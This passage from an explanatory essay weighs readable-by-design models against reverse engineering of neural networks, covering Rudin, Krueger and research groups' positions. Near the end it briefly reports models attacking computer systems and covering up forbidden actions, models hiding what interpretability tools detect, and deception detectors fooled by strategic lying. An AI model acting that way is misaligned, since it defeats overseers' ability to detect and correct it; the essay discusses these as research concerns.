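Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

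Reverse engineering is less vulnerable to this mistake because it examines a network's weights and activations as well as its answers, but it can still go wrong because several mechanisms can pass the same tests. Rudin also argues more generally that an explanation that matched a model perfectly could replace it. For example, anyone who needs reliable addition can run Michaud and colleagues' verified program for binary addition and ignore the network it came from.

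### Readability, accuracy and cost

Rudin's proposal is attractive only if readable models aren't much less accurate, and she calls it a myth that they have to be. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each person.

The longer questionnaire also creates more opportunities for error. If someone enters each of 130 answers with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

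Rudin's other evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the researchers find problems in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful inputs.

A shortage of readable models in some field is weak evidence that nobody could build one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to. Companies may also have little reason to try, because they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can apply.

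These arguments are strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. Rudin is more cautious about images, saying that some forms of readability are possible without losing accuracy. Her examples provide little evidence about models that write text or code, where a short list of rules has no obvious inputs.

Weight-sparse transformers make language models more readable, but they still need far more computation than ordinary transformers. In 2025, DeepMind's team saw no signs that such techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models, and Gao agrees that sparse training itself can't scale to them.

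Cammarata gives some reason for optimism. Changes that engineers had designed to help deep networks learn also made InceptionV1's neurons easier to interpret, so capability and interpretability improved together. But researchers still had to study the neurons after training.

A buyer who needs a readable system for tabular data should ask for a serious attempt at one and compare it with the best unrestricted model on new cases. If the readable system is still much less accurate after several attempts, that suggests the readability constraint is too tight. For a task that only a large language model can do, neither route can currently provide a full explanation of the system in advance, so current large language models don't meet a strict requirement to know how the system works.

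### Engineering against reverse engineering

In 2022 the AI researcher David Krueger published *Cars and Elephants*, an argument by analogy against mechanistic interpretability. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, restates the point by contrasting two starting points. Deep learning produces advanced systems that people don't understand well, and reverse engineering could help people understand them better. "Well-founded AI", a term Krueger borrows from Stuart Russell, produces less advanced systems that people do understand, and better engineering could make them more capable.

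Krueger thinks that competition favours reverse engineering, because existing neural networks already work well, while safety favours building systems with known mechanisms. He calls this a gross simplification. Researchers can also combine the two approaches.

Krueger considers another argument for reverse engineering, based on the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. If people could reliably recognise a correct explanation of a network, they could train networks freely and search for explanations afterwards. He doubts that anyone can verify this assumption, and the results on non-identifiability support his doubt.

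One reply to Krueger is that engineering doesn't guarantee understanding either. A large codebase may have many faults that its programmers didn't foresee, even if they label and comment everything, so someone would still have to investigate how the finished system behaves. Gupta and colleagues could not explain every component that affected the output even in the small transformers they built for InterpBench.

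Krueger agrees that people should test any system before deploying it, but he doesn't accept that this favours reverse engineering. He thinks the main obstacle, for a system complex enough to matter, is that people may not be able to understand a full explanation of it. He sees no reason why an explanation recovered from a trained network would be easier to understand than one written by a system's designers.

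There is good evidence for this obstacle. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, while a 27-billion-parameter model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token. A commenter on Gao's post adds that even a narrow question can require knowledge of the whole model, because to be certain of the answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it.

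Computers can do some of this checking, as an automatic checker did for Jiang and colleagues' programs. The two routes are less equal here than Krueger suggests, because a builder can choose a form that a computer can check, while a reverse engineer has to work with whatever training produced.

However, a checker needs an exact statement of what to prove. That statement is easy to write for a rule about strings, such as "no three 0s in a row", but much harder for a goal like "doesn't deceive its users". For goals like that, the difficulty Krueger describes remains for both routes.

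Another argument for reverse engineering is that people may have to study capable trained models before they know how to build readable ones. This has worked at small scale, where researchers learned enough from InceptionV1's curve detectors to write similar ones by hand. Nobody has done the same for a large language model, so there is no evidence yet that the approach can produce a readable replacement for one.

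### Where research groups stand

In December 2025, DeepMind's team said it had changed direction over the previous year, partly because progress towards complete reverse engineering had disappointed it. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and backup components made ablations hard to interpret. The team also wanted to study behaviours that older models hadn't shown, in settings where models use tools and reason at length.

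The team now partially reverse-engineers advanced models and uses test cases built with planted behaviours. It expects less from open-ended study of toy models and GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not occur in frontier models. It still regards complete reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several.

This leaves open how much a partial explanation can miss. The team suspects that networks combine some clear structure with a long tail of messy rules, and accepts methods that ignore the messy rules. It also warns that researchers can overfit to a practical test. For example, a lie detector might score well by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but fail on strategic deception.

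Gao published his case for full understanding a few days after DeepMind's announcement, as a personal opinion, not the position of OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares partial methods to finding a software fault by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several false assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI may differ greatly from current models, and he expects a method to be more dependable if people know why it works.

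Gao's plan relies on both routes. Researchers would build a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learn to build a readable GPT-2. They might also use sparse models to explain small parts of existing models. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. He reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

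Anthropic once had a similar ambition. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described the aim as a kind of MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. In December 2026 Lindsey gave two reasons why the company's interpretability team had turned to nearer-term work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the team needed to investigate particular incidents.

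This work requires only enough reverse engineering to answer a specific question about an existing model. It is unclear how long the tools will stay reliable. A commenter on Gao's post warns that using them to correct models may lead the models to hide what the tools detect. Some Anthropic researchers also kept working on more complete explanations of very small models. As recently as August 2026, Turner and colleagues described reading a network like a computer program as an ambitious hope for the field, and pursued it in a one-layer transformer.

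Goodfire hopes that reverse engineering will make it possible to build networks with known mechanisms. In *on optimism for interpretability*, the company says that better tools could help people move from powerful but unreliable AI to "intentionally designed systems", and that frontier models could be understandable. To test that claim, someone would have to use what they learn from a trained model to design a new one, predict how the new model will behave, and show that it is still capable enough for people to want to use.
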